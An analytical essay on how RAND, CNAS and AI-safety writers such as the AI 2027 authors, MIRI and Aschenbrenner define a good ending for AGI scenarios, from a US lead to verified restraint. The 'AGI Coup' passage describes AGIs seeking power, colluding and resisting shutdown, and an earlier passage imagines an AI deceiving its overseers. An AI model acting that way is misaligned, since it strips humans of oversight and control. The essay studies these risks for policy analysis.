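# What counts as a good ending in national-security and AI-safety scenarios of AGI

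## How a scenario defines success

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do any intellectual task a human can. Two groups of writers use scenarios, or stories of how events might unfold, to explore what might happen if someone built it. They offer these scenarios as forecasts, warnings, planning aids or recommendations. Defence and foreign-policy analysts mostly ask how AGI would affect the balance of power between states, especially the United States and China. AI-safety forecasters start from the fear that humans will lose control of the AI itself.

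A scenario's success condition is the state of the world that its author would count as a good outcome by the time the story ends. Authors often leave this condition unstated. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that governments cannot sensibly regulate or react to AI without knowing what they are aiming for, and that people can't even picture AI going well.

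The security scenarios come largely from think tanks that advise the US government. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI exists to help decisionmakers prepare for AGI, and its staff have run hundreds of "Day After" simulations. In each one, participants face an acute crisis for US national or economic security that is also a signpost on the way to transformative AI, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, offers "informed speculation" about how AGI would affect competition with China.

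Safety scenarios tend to come from small nonprofits. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways the world's governments might respond to advanced AI.

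The two groups read each other's work. RAND researchers cite *AI 2027*, and Barnett and Scher wrote partly for national-security officials. But they disagree about whether loss of control or the balance of power matters more. CNAS treats loss of control as one of five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing. Barnett and Scher think it would make the balance of power irrelevant, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would cause human extinction whichever country had built it.

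### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary a little. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. CNAS requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. AGI could soon lead to superintelligence if there is an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. Developers train and run AI on compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres.

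Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers meant it to have. *AI 2027* points out that this leaves open whose goals they are: an aligned AI will follow human orders, "but which humans?" Legitimate oversight is control of AI by people who get their authority from those the AI affects and who answer to them. Either can exist without the other. A superintelligence that faithfully carried out the wishes of six executives would be aligned but not legitimately overseen. An elected assembly might oversee an AI legitimately, following every proper procedure, while the AI deceived it.

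A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate every rival. Whether AGI would confer one is disputed. CNAS argues that a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. In their summary of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect the leading country to accumulate a decisive advantage by default. A country can live with coming second if AGI is one more powerful technology, but a decisive advantage would let the winner decide how long that country stays independent.

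Lock-in is a distribution of power or values that no one can change. Barnett and Scher list it as one of the four catastrophes they most want to avoid, and give a stable, global authoritarian regime as their example. The definition also covers a benevolent hegemony that nobody could ever remove.

### Forecasts, planning sets and recommendations

Scenarios also differ in purpose. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts them by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target chosen in advance. Aalto University teaches these types as predictive, explorative and normative. Among AGI scenarios, forecasts describe what their authors expect, and planning sets describe several futures to prepare for. Only recommendations, which describe what their authors want, openly identify a good ending.

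*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its authors call it "not a recommendation or exhortation". They attach the same warning to the more hopeful of its two endings, in which the leading American company slows down, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible, then asked what would most likely leave humans in control from the same starting point. Human control is therefore a success condition, if a thin one, and it shaped the second ending more than likelihood did. A reviewer in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* admired the scenario as a whole but found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. Even so, readers must choose between two buttons, one for each ending, and may well take the hopeful one as advice.

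Scenario sets made for planning look more neutral, since planners can prepare for a future without endorsing it. Pavel and colleagues at RAND chose their eight futures for impact rather than probability, tested them in 26 interviews and made no specific policy recommendations. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives policymakers five scenarios with ten endings for stress-testing their plans. But preferences still affect how outcomes are grouped. The RAND team grouped them largely by whether AGI empowers the United States, its adversaries or neither, and described one as positive "from a U.S. perspective". CFG sorted its scenarios by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, not by how any one country fares.

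The clearest recommendation is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team published in July 2026. In its Plan A, the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence to 2040. The team wants this outcome but thinks it unlikely. In the write-up of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the team put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent.

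Many documents mix scenario planning with recommendations. CNAS assumes AGI for the sake of argument, as a planner would, and then advises US policymakers, among other things, to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The reader has to infer what sort of world these actions should produce. Barnett and Scher set out four scenarios and favour one, but they also ask what a successful end state would be in each, which is unusual.

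### Three success conditions

Most of the answers come down to three, alone or in combination.

One definition of success is a lasting lead for the United States or its allies. The leading side has better AI than its rivals, gets more economic and military use out of it, and stays ahead. The lead can fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage, but one that China closed within a year would not count.

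Another definition of success is verified restraint, an agreement to limit AI development in which each party can check that the others are complying. By this standard, whether the parties could detect cheating matters more than who is ahead.

Another of the three good endings is an aligned superintelligence under legitimate oversight. It is the only one that requires someone to build a superintelligence. It also requires a technical achievement, aligning the system, and a separate political one, establishing legitimate oversight.

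Authors often use one condition as a means to another. Barnett and Scher describe, and reject, a "US National Project" based on stories told by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The US government races to build superintelligence, the superintelligence turns out to be aligned (they say "miraculously"), and the government then uses its decisive advantage to impose restraint by quashing competing projects. *AI 2040* instead uses restraint to buy time for alignment. It rests on the belief, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Restraint could also preserve a lead, which gives the country in front a reason to propose that everyone stop where they are.

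One way to tell whether someone wants restraint for its own sake or as a way to stay ahead is to ask whether they would let China catch up first in exchange for flawless inspections. Someone who wanted restraint for its own sake probably would, but someone who wanted to stay ahead would not.

### Four questions for an unstated condition

When authors don't state their success condition, readers can usually infer it from the last scene. The relevant details are who holds decisive power, what has happened to the rival, who agreed to the result, and whether anyone can undo it.

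The holder of power might be a government, a group of states, a company, an AI, or nobody. An American victory could still be a loss for most Americans if one person or a small group held all the power. *AI 2027* warns that an individual or small group with total control over superintelligence could seize total power, and would then no longer have to obey the law or listen to the public or even their former allies.

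The same authors predict that racing the rival to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". A scenario that ends in peace and prosperity may depend on a surrender that the story covers in one sentence. It is worth checking whether the losing side had any choice.

Consent is often narrower than it looks, because two governments can sign an agreement that binds everyone on Earth. In Plan A, according to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, other countries join later as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and follow the rules in exchange for a share of the benefits. This involves much more consent than conquest would, but less than a treaty that all of them had negotiated.

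Kokotajlo made reversibility one of the four principles of Plan A. He told his interviewer in Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal collapses, the data centres built since the signing should be destroyed, so that nobody restarts the race with far more compute than before. But an arrangement that is easy to leave may not survive its first serious dispute. An author who wants a permanent American lead will see being hard to undo as a strength of an arrangement, while one who fears lock-in will see it as the main flaw.

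### An invented example

Suppose the best American models are nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones when both governments announce that they will stop training larger models. Companies in both countries continue to sell the models they already have. The four questions are easy to answer on that day: nobody holds decisive power, China is intact but behind, two governments have agreed, and either can withdraw.

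If success means a lasting American lead, whether a US-China agreement to freeze AI development counts as a good ending depends on its terms. If each country must stop where it stands, the freeze preserves a gap that competition might have closed, and American firms can keep using their better models for growth and weapons. But the agreement might instead set a single ceiling for both countries, at the size of the largest American model. China could then train up to that ceiling and eliminate the American lead. Alexander reports that the Plan A team counts this among Beijing's reasons to sign, because China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Under either version, the United States would give up its chance of a decisive advantage.

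By the standard of verified restraint, two announcements achieve nothing until each side can check the other. *AI 2027* describes a deal in which both countries turn their chips off as the easiest to verify, because inspectors only have to confirm that the machines are off. The invented deal is harder to verify because its chips keep running to serve customers. Inspectors must know where the chips are and tell permitted work from forbidden training, perhaps with monitoring devices in the hardware. If the checks work, the freeze is a success and the nine months hardly matter, but the success may not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties held for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

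Someone who defines success as an aligned superintelligence under legitimate oversight cannot yet judge whether the freeze is a good ending, because its value depends on what researchers achieve during it. Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades, and they list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. The hypothetical deal also limits the size of models but not improvements in software, and Barnett and Scher allow for an intelligence explosion that comes from software alone, on existing hardware. Both governments could comply with the deal and still end up with a superintelligence that neither controls. The deal also has limited legitimacy, because two governments are deciding for everybody else.

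If the inspections hold for three years under the single ceiling and Chinese models draw level with American ones, an advocate of an American lead would consider the agreement a failure, while an advocate of verified restraint would think it was working as it should. Someone waiting for an aligned superintelligence might be relieved that no government could own it alone, but would still want to know how the alignment research was going.

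## RAND and CNAS: outcomes judged by their effect on US power

In their July 2025 report, Pavel and colleagues at RAND sort eight AGI futures by what AGI does to American power. They never say what a good future would look like, but readers can infer a success condition from this sorting. AGI leaves the United States stronger in two of the futures. The other six contain an armed stand-off with China, Chinese dominance, general chaos, rule by machines, a treaty that both sides cheat on, and an approaching war.

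### How RAND built its eight futures

The method draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers described in 1993. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, ask which of them could fail, and choose signposts that would warn of a failure. Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. For each future, they wrote a short story and discussed what would have to be true for it to happen.

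Pavel and colleagues started from the academic literature but found the subject "highly undertheorized", so they also read what companies, journalists and technologists had said. They drafted scenarios, put them to AI researchers, foreign-policy thinkers and former policymakers in the 26 interviews, and then revised them. They warn that, because most interviewees were AI experts, the scenarios may lean towards technical matters and reflect the experts' blind spots.

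They chose extreme outcomes over likely ones because even a small chance of something terrible can justify preparing for it. The number of good and bad endings therefore doesn't indicate how likely each kind is.

The eight futures come from two questions. One is how centralised AGI development is, meaning whether a single country or small group builds it or many do. Expensive chips push towards centralisation, and export controls can too. Cheap training methods and the ease of copying a finished model, which is mostly software, push the other way. Pavel and colleagues chose this question partly because US policy can affect the answer.

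The other question is whom AGI empowers. It could strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because development halts. A country counts as stronger if its relative national power is greater than it was before AGI. The interviewees generally disliked thinking of the result as the United States "winning" or "losing", and expected a large transformation with very mixed effects. Pavel and colleagues therefore used four outcomes instead of two, but still judged them by national power.

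| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Many developers** | Coalition of democracies | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| **One leader** | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

### Futures with many developers

In the coalition of democracies scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. It helps defenders about as much as attackers, so the military balance holds. American firms, universities and defence organisations adopt it quickly. Washington and its allies restrict access to the chips and data needed for the most advanced systems, and the European Union and the United States agree on common rules. China and Russia can't make full use of their own breakthroughs. The United States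 ends up as global leader, with a widening gap between the American side and its rivals.

For this to happen, the United States must stay ahead in research and talent, and private companies must earn enough from AGI to keep paying for it. Allies must cooperate on export controls, because Washington doesn't control the chip supply chain alone. Being first must also matter, but Pavel and colleagues admit they don't know whether it will, since a country that copies quickly might get most of the benefit. Developers must also make AGI reliable and keep its behaviour in line with human priorities. Pavel and colleagues point out that this technical assumption is separate from the geopolitical ones, so a well-run alliance could still build a system it couldn't control.

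Cold War 2 also has more than one developer, but AGI is so expensive that only large firms and states can afford it. The United States and China each try to deny the other what it needs, and both fail. They end up with roughly equivalent AGI, fleets of autonomous aircraft and submarines, and an unresolved dispute over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Each tries to get other countries to depend on its AGI. They have little room to coordinate on safety. Pavel and colleagues suggest greater transparency and "Track Two" diplomacy (talks between unofficial experts) to lower the danger.

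In Cold War 2, neither country defeats the other, and the American systems are as good as the Chinese ones. Pavel and colleagues nevertheless list it among the futures that empower US adversaries, because they compare it with the period before AGI, when the United States had a clear economic and military edge. Against that baseline, a tie counts as an American loss. The Plan A team thinks an enforced tie is one of the things that would attract Beijing to its deal. By RAND's measure, a deal that produced such a tie would also count as empowering US adversaries, even if it removed most of the danger.

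In the Wild Frontier, AGI is cheap and easy to build. Export controls fail, and powerful models spread because developers publish them or thieves steal them. Corporations, criminals and political radicals acquire AGI along with states, and some of the less careful ones train superintelligence. People set these systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check. Some of the systems malfunction, which may cause disasters such as damage to critical infrastructure. Governments have to deal with all this at once and lose power to everyone else. Pavel and colleagues compare the situation to what Americans feared in the 1960s after China's first nuclear test, when they thought many other countries would soon have the bomb.

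The Corked Bottle begins when a large AI malfunction, perhaps one that damages infrastructure, frightens governments into signing a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into data centres. The United States and China both sign but keep funding AGI in secret, though more slowly than before. Verification is patchy, so each watches the other for suspicious signs, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or an unexplained jump in economic growth. The scenario ends with each power considering whether to break the treaty openly.

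### Futures with one leader

The New '90s scenario is named after the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival. American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. AGI is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them, which favours attackers, so Washington takes direct control of development and decides not to spread the technology widely. Other countries are more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in using it. American AGI speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, bringing massive economic growth and a stronger military.

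By the end, the United States controls the most advanced AGI and decides who can use it and how to distribute the benefits. Pavel and colleagues assume that alignment succeeds, that policymakers find ways to manage the social disruption, and that AGI doesn't undermine the state's legitimacy. They describe arrangements for deploying AGI safely, but not how citizens would restrain a government that controlled it. The four questions from the previous section have uncomfortable answers here. One government holds decisive power, its rivals have fallen too far behind to challenge it, and other countries have had no say. The story leaves open whether anyone could later undo the arrangement.

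In the Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China leads. AGI suits centralised regimes because they can introduce it quickly and suppress the side effects. Automated surveillance lets them repress dissidents with near-perfect accuracy, and robots replace low-skilled workers. Pavel and colleagues add that a loyal, truthful AGI adviser would solve the problem of dictators getting bad advice because subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. China spreads its influence through Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared compute.

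In this future, the United States suffers from disinformation, high unemployment and civil unrest. It tries to stop depending on Chinese manufacturing, which slows its growth and annoys allies whose economies are tied to China's. The United States ends up weaker, with weaker alliances. Pavel and colleagues describe what happens to people under Chinese surveillance, but to explain why China gains power. The effect on dissidents doesn't affect which column the future goes into.

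The AGI Coup scenario depicts loss of control, the central fear of the safety community. A few companies race to build AGI, use it to speed up AI research, and soon have systems clearly better than humans. Militaries come to rely on them. The safeguards are too weak, and the AGIs seek power and have the chance to take it. They coordinate and become so essential that people who notice them misbehaving can't switch them off. A coalition controlled by AGIs ends up as the world's dominant power and shapes policy for its own benefit.

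Pavel and colleagues support parts of this story by citing experiments in which AI systems learned unintended goals, and research on automation bias, the tendency of human supervisors to defer to a machine. They are less sure that AGIs would collude on such a scale, and they don't try to explain how the takeover would work. They also allow that AGIs could gain control gradually, as people hand over one function after another because the machines are more efficient.

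Mushroom Cloud Computing starts with a growing American lead that China sees as a military threat. China is also short of advanced chips because the United States has cut off its supply. Its leaders fear both economic strangulation and losing power. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor. China might threaten or attack Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or take other drastic action before the American lead becomes irreversible. RAND labels this future "War", although the story ends with only the danger of a conflict escalating out of control.

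Unlike Japan in 1941, China has nuclear weapons and depends heavily on world trade, and Pavel and colleagues think this might restrain it. They also note that China's beliefs about AGI could matter more than AGI's actual capabilities. The scenario is awkward for anyone who wants a lasting lead, because the chip restrictions that could lead to war could also help produce two good endings elsewhere in the set. American allies restrict chips in the coalition of democracies, and export controls are one possible reason for the rest of the world's delay in the New '90s.

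### Favourable to whom?

Pavel and colleagues ask early on whether centralised or decentralised development leads to favourable consequences "for the United States". They usually count consequences for allies too, but not for the rest of the world. In their lessons for policymakers, they describe investment in American AI leadership as a "foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios". These must be the coalition of democracies and the New '90s, the only scenarios in which the US leads and the outcome is good.

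An earlier draft used a different standard. In the interviews, RAND's researchers grouped futures under "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". The wins were the New Renaissance, in which humans kept AGI in check and used it for an age of discovery, and the first version of the Corked Bottle, in which governments halted development because the risks seemed too great. The losses were a world in which AGI itself won, anarchy, and "The SuperAGIPower", in which one country or alliance predominated and left everyone else "out in the AGI cold".

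One country dominating AGI therefore counted as a failure of governance in the interviews, but in the final report it can be the best available outcome if that country is the United States. The New '90s is more detailed than the draft and includes better domestic policy, but it still excludes other countries, the feature that made the SuperAGIPower a failure under the earlier standard.

The New Renaissance no longer appears, likely because the table has no natural place for a gain shared by all. If AGI made every country much richer and healthier in equal proportion, relative power wouldn't change. Pavel and colleagues' interest in extreme outcomes can't fully explain the omission, since an unprecedented era of scientific progress is also extreme. They do mention a possible fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of the rest of the world, but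 they fold it into the first two columns because, they say, one side usually gains more.

The interviewees had more varied hopes. Some wanted a "CERN for AI", a single multilateral body that would develop AGI, modelled on the European physics laboratory. Several proposed a partnership between governments and companies that might include America's rivals. Others preferred permanent US leadership with trusted partners, and some thought a smaller partnership would bring more of AGI's benefits to the United States. The final scheme reflects one side of this disagreement.

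### Are the halts successes or failures?

Pavel and colleagues define a halt as an outcome in which nobody develops AGI and which "therefore, has no impact on geopolitics". By that definition, a halt is neither a success nor a failure. They call halts "off-ramp" scenarios and include them to remind policymakers that stopping is possible.

The stories don't fit the definition very well. In the Corked Bottle, American and Chinese researchers are still working on AGI, and the treaty has changed how both countries spy on each other and plan for war. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating although both would be better off if neither did. They think it could lead to mutual destruction at any time. The treaty does slow both countries down and keep AGI away from terrorists and other unaccountable groups, so it is best described as a partial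 success that may not last.

Mushroom Cloud Computing fits even less well, since a war between the United States and China would affect geopolitics. The war is a catastrophe that happens to stop AI development. Grouping it with a treaty makes sense if the only question is whether AGI arrives, but the two have almost nothing in common for someone choosing between futures.

None of the eight futures contains verified restraint. Pavel and colleagues gave the only treaty poor inspections, and they don't consider what would happen if the inspections worked. Their choice is defensible, since many interviewees doubted that international governance was feasible and countries have cheated on arms control agreements many times. But a policymaker who read only these scenarios would see restraint tried once, with both sides breaking the rules, and might conclude that any other attempt would go the same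 way.

### CNAS and the management of rivalry

In an August 2026 CNAS report, Jacob Stokes takes AGI as given and reasons from the history of US-China competition and international relations, rather than writing stories with endings. After defining AGI and assessing how it could emerge, he turns to China's vision for AI and uses four "lenses", or interpretations, to ask whether the country is trying to build AGI. He concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it might never do so.

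Stokes then describes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries. Besides loss of control, these are faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, and the political effects of all these. He looks for the limits of each because he thinks the debate "often veers into the fantastical". AGI would make a country more powerful only if it did particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives.

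The CNAS report comes closest to scenarios in its sequence of four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. Stokes warns that the phases may blur together, since AGI might not arrive at a single moment or in a form that outsiders can observe. That would be a problem for any plan that requires officials to act once China reaches AGI.

In the executive summary, Stokes says that rivalry and the need for some coordination will remain in constant tension, and that policymakers should manage this tension instead of trying to resolve it. He rejects both "unmanaged competition" and "unrealistic cooperation". He describes a phase in which both countries have AGI, but he names no end state and doesn't say whether Washington should welcome, tolerate or try to prevent that phase.

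His nine recommendations give a better idea of what he would count as a good outcome:

- To keep the United States competitive, he wants a balance of near-term and long-term investments in AI, and controls to stop American technology and resources from helping China.
- To avoid surprises, he wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the best systems.
- Abroad, he wants diplomatic channels with allies and with China, action against authoritarian digital infrastructure, and AGI services that are compatible with democracy and don't unnecessarily limit other countries' choices.
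- At home and abroad, he wants programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society.
- If China seems likely to win, he wants the United States to have rehearsed how it might intervene, and to be ready to copy or steal the technology.

Together, these suggest that the United States would succeed by never being behind for long, avoiding war, and keeping democracies intact while the competition continues. This outcome is more modest than the New '90s and doesn't depend on a decisive strategic advantage. It also has no end point, so it's hard to say how much danger would be acceptable along the way or when the United States could stop competing.

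The recommendation about intervention attracted the most attention. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Stokes on what a "laggard state" might do to the leading country. It could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack, or bomb the data centres. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins presents this as a call to prepare for strikes on China. The summary of the CNAS report is more cautious. It recommends an exercise to test "when and how" the United States might intervene, and warns that the race could increase the risk of military conflict.

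Either country could be the laggard. In RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing it is China, which considers desperate measures to stop an American lead. Stokes's nine recommendations deal with the opposite case, in which the United States is behind. None mentions protecting American data centres from a Chinese attack, although the reasoning that might lead Washington to strike applies equally to Beijing. An analyst whose priority was avoiding war would presumably start by reducing both sides' incentive to attack first. A more hopeful sign, according to CNAS, is that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

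### What players tried to secure in Two Moonshots

RAND's crisis exercises give some evidence of what people want when they have to choose quickly. According to RAND's Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios by the time the first report on them appeared. These totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders, so the results don't show what serving officials alone would do.

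Predd and colleagues describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players, acting as senior US officials, discuss what this means and what to recommend to the president. Then a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

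Players first wanted to know which claims were true, because China's deadline might be unrealistic and the American company had an obvious reason to exaggerate. They wanted the government to have its own experts to judge such claims at home and abroad, and a framework for working with AI companies. They also wanted a quick way to find out whether being first to AGI would bring a lasting advantage or only a few months of prestige.

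Many players also wanted to help the American companies. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they saw an opportunity to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. But some options would have helped American AI while making a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously players considered those options depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

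The players disagreed most deeply about the goal. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, or understanding, with China "in service of longer-term human security". All the players had the same briefing and advised the same imaginary president, but they judged the dangers differently.

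Some players in RAND's exercise recommended a deal, even though its focus on US national security and its opening emergency, Chinese progress, might be expected to push everyone towards competition. This matters for interpreting the rest of RAND's work, because it shows that people asked about American interests don't automatically favour an American lead.

### Should a US research body judge by US interests?

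A defender of RAND and CNAS could reply that it is normal for American think tanks to judge outcomes by their effect on US power, because they advise officials whose job is to protect the United States. Researchers in Beijing presumably ask what AGI would do for China. Officials could also easily dismiss advice that ignored national interests, and the officials who most need to listen are those in the countries most likely to build AGI.

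The defender could add that American interests include everyone's survival. An AGI that escaped control would be a disaster for the United States too. Pavel and colleagues recognise this when they say that the difficulty of alignment underlies all eight futures, and that safety protocols may be necessary whatever happens between governments. Girven lists a "Robot Insurgency" among RAND's other exercises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats an all-out race to AGI as itself a serious risk to American security.

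This defence works well against the charge that security analysts don't care about loss of control, but it is weaker as a justification for measuring outcomes by relative power. A disaster that hurt every country equally would leave the balance of power unchanged, as would a cure for cancer that every country received on the same day. Someone could care a great deal about both and still be unable to record them on RAND's scale.

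RAND's third column includes both the Wild Frontier and the AGI Coup, since both weaken the United States and its adversaries. In the Wild Frontier, governments struggle against newly powerful companies and criminals but might recover. In the AGI Coup, AGIs rule and nobody can turn them off. Most people would consider the coup far worse, and Barnett and Scher would consider that difference more important than anything in the first two columns. Pavel and colleagues describe the coup vividly enough that a careful reader will see the danger, but an official who compared policies using only the table could easily miss it.

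The measure also favors outcomes that are good for the American state but bad for other people. In the New '90s, other countries get whatever access Washington chooses to give them. Latin America, Africa and the Middle East appear in the eight futures almost only as places where China might gain influence. Pavel and colleagues pay more attention to ordinary Americans. They consider unemployment and unrest, but mainly for how these could strengthen or weaken the country.

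RAND researchers have used broader standards elsewhere. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sorted four earlier scenarios by who controlled AI. American companies led in one, the US government took over in another, and China surprised everyone in a third. In the fourth, governments around the world funded a consortium with companies, universities and civil society. The consortium produced economic growth and "equitable, safe, and secure" AI, which was a good ending for many countries. The paper also asked what governments should do "to protect humanity", while recommending that the United States maintain its lead in innovation.

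Two later pieces by RAND staff emphasize different goals. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, want Washington to "mitigate risks and turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", but do not say which should take priority when the two conflict. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, start from what humanity needs to benefit from AI. They say people must keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI, and the world must be stable enough for them to build the institutions that make this possible.

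The criticism of the 2025 report therefore seems right, but it applies more to how the report scores outcomes than to its choice of audience. RAND can advise the US government and still record what happens to everyone else, as its researchers did before that report and have done since. Neither of the conditions that Predd and Baker's team proposed in 2026 requires the United States to be ahead of China. Arguing that an American lead is the best way to meet them would require evidence about what the United States would do with its power.

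## A lasting lead for the United States and its allies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has made the fullest case that an American lead would be good for everyone. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade of AI. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that an alliance of democracies must reach superintelligence well before China. In his good ending, the United States is far ahead, China accepts a settlement, and American power stops anyone else from using superintelligence to build new weapons of mass destruction.

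### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts with military power. A country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could get through decades of weapons research in a few years. Aschenbrenner compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had much better technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

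He expects this advantage to overcome nuclear weapons too. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might disable them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. If the intelligence explosion were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks there are countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

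Aschenbrenner also argues that a dictator with this power could make their rule at home permanent. Robot police and soldiers would obey one leader perfectly, and AI lie detectors could find anyone disloyal, so the regime would no longer have to fear coups or popular revolts. He says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a society that can experiment and correct its mistakes, not only because he thinks American values are better. The same reasoning is grounds to worry about any permanent winner, including a democratic one. He partly concedes this when he says that whoever has superintelligence will face a "terrible temptation" to crush dissent.

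He didn't think the United States would win automatically. In the decade before he wrote, China had built new electricity capacity roughly equal to the total capacity of the United States. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the best American algorithms, or even a finished model, so he recommended most urgently that the AI companies improve their security.

The lead is also supposed to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner expects that developers will need to slow down at critical moments, perhaps for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, to check that they can still control their systems. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. A country with a two-year lead could do this, but would be too afraid of losing if its lead were only two months.

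He dismisses a treaty because it would be too easy to break. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s left both sides with thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could gain everything. He would therefore wait to negotiate until it was clear that the United States would win. China would have to accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules. In return, the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

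### Amodei's coalition and US policy

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", as Katzke and Futerman (2024) note in *The Manhattan Trap*. The phrase refers to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, which left the democracies without a serious rival. Amodei called the strategy an "entente", meaning an alliance against authoritarian states. Some players in RAND's exercises, by contrast, wanted an entente with China.

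Amodei's coalition would also offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, hoping that even its adversaries would eventually prefer this bargain to fighting. He emphasizes winning over the rest of the world more than Aschenbrenner does, and his good ending sounds more permanent. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty and Superintelligence* describes it as "perhaps even securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark objects that the strategy is against American security interests, regardless of its ethics.

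The US government has also said that it wants to win. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance", and they quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and promising that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else.

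These statements don't make clear what would count as winning. A race needs a finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think only a decisive strategic advantage could be the finish line in AI. "Dominance" could mean such an advantage, or it could mean that American companies keep the largest market share.

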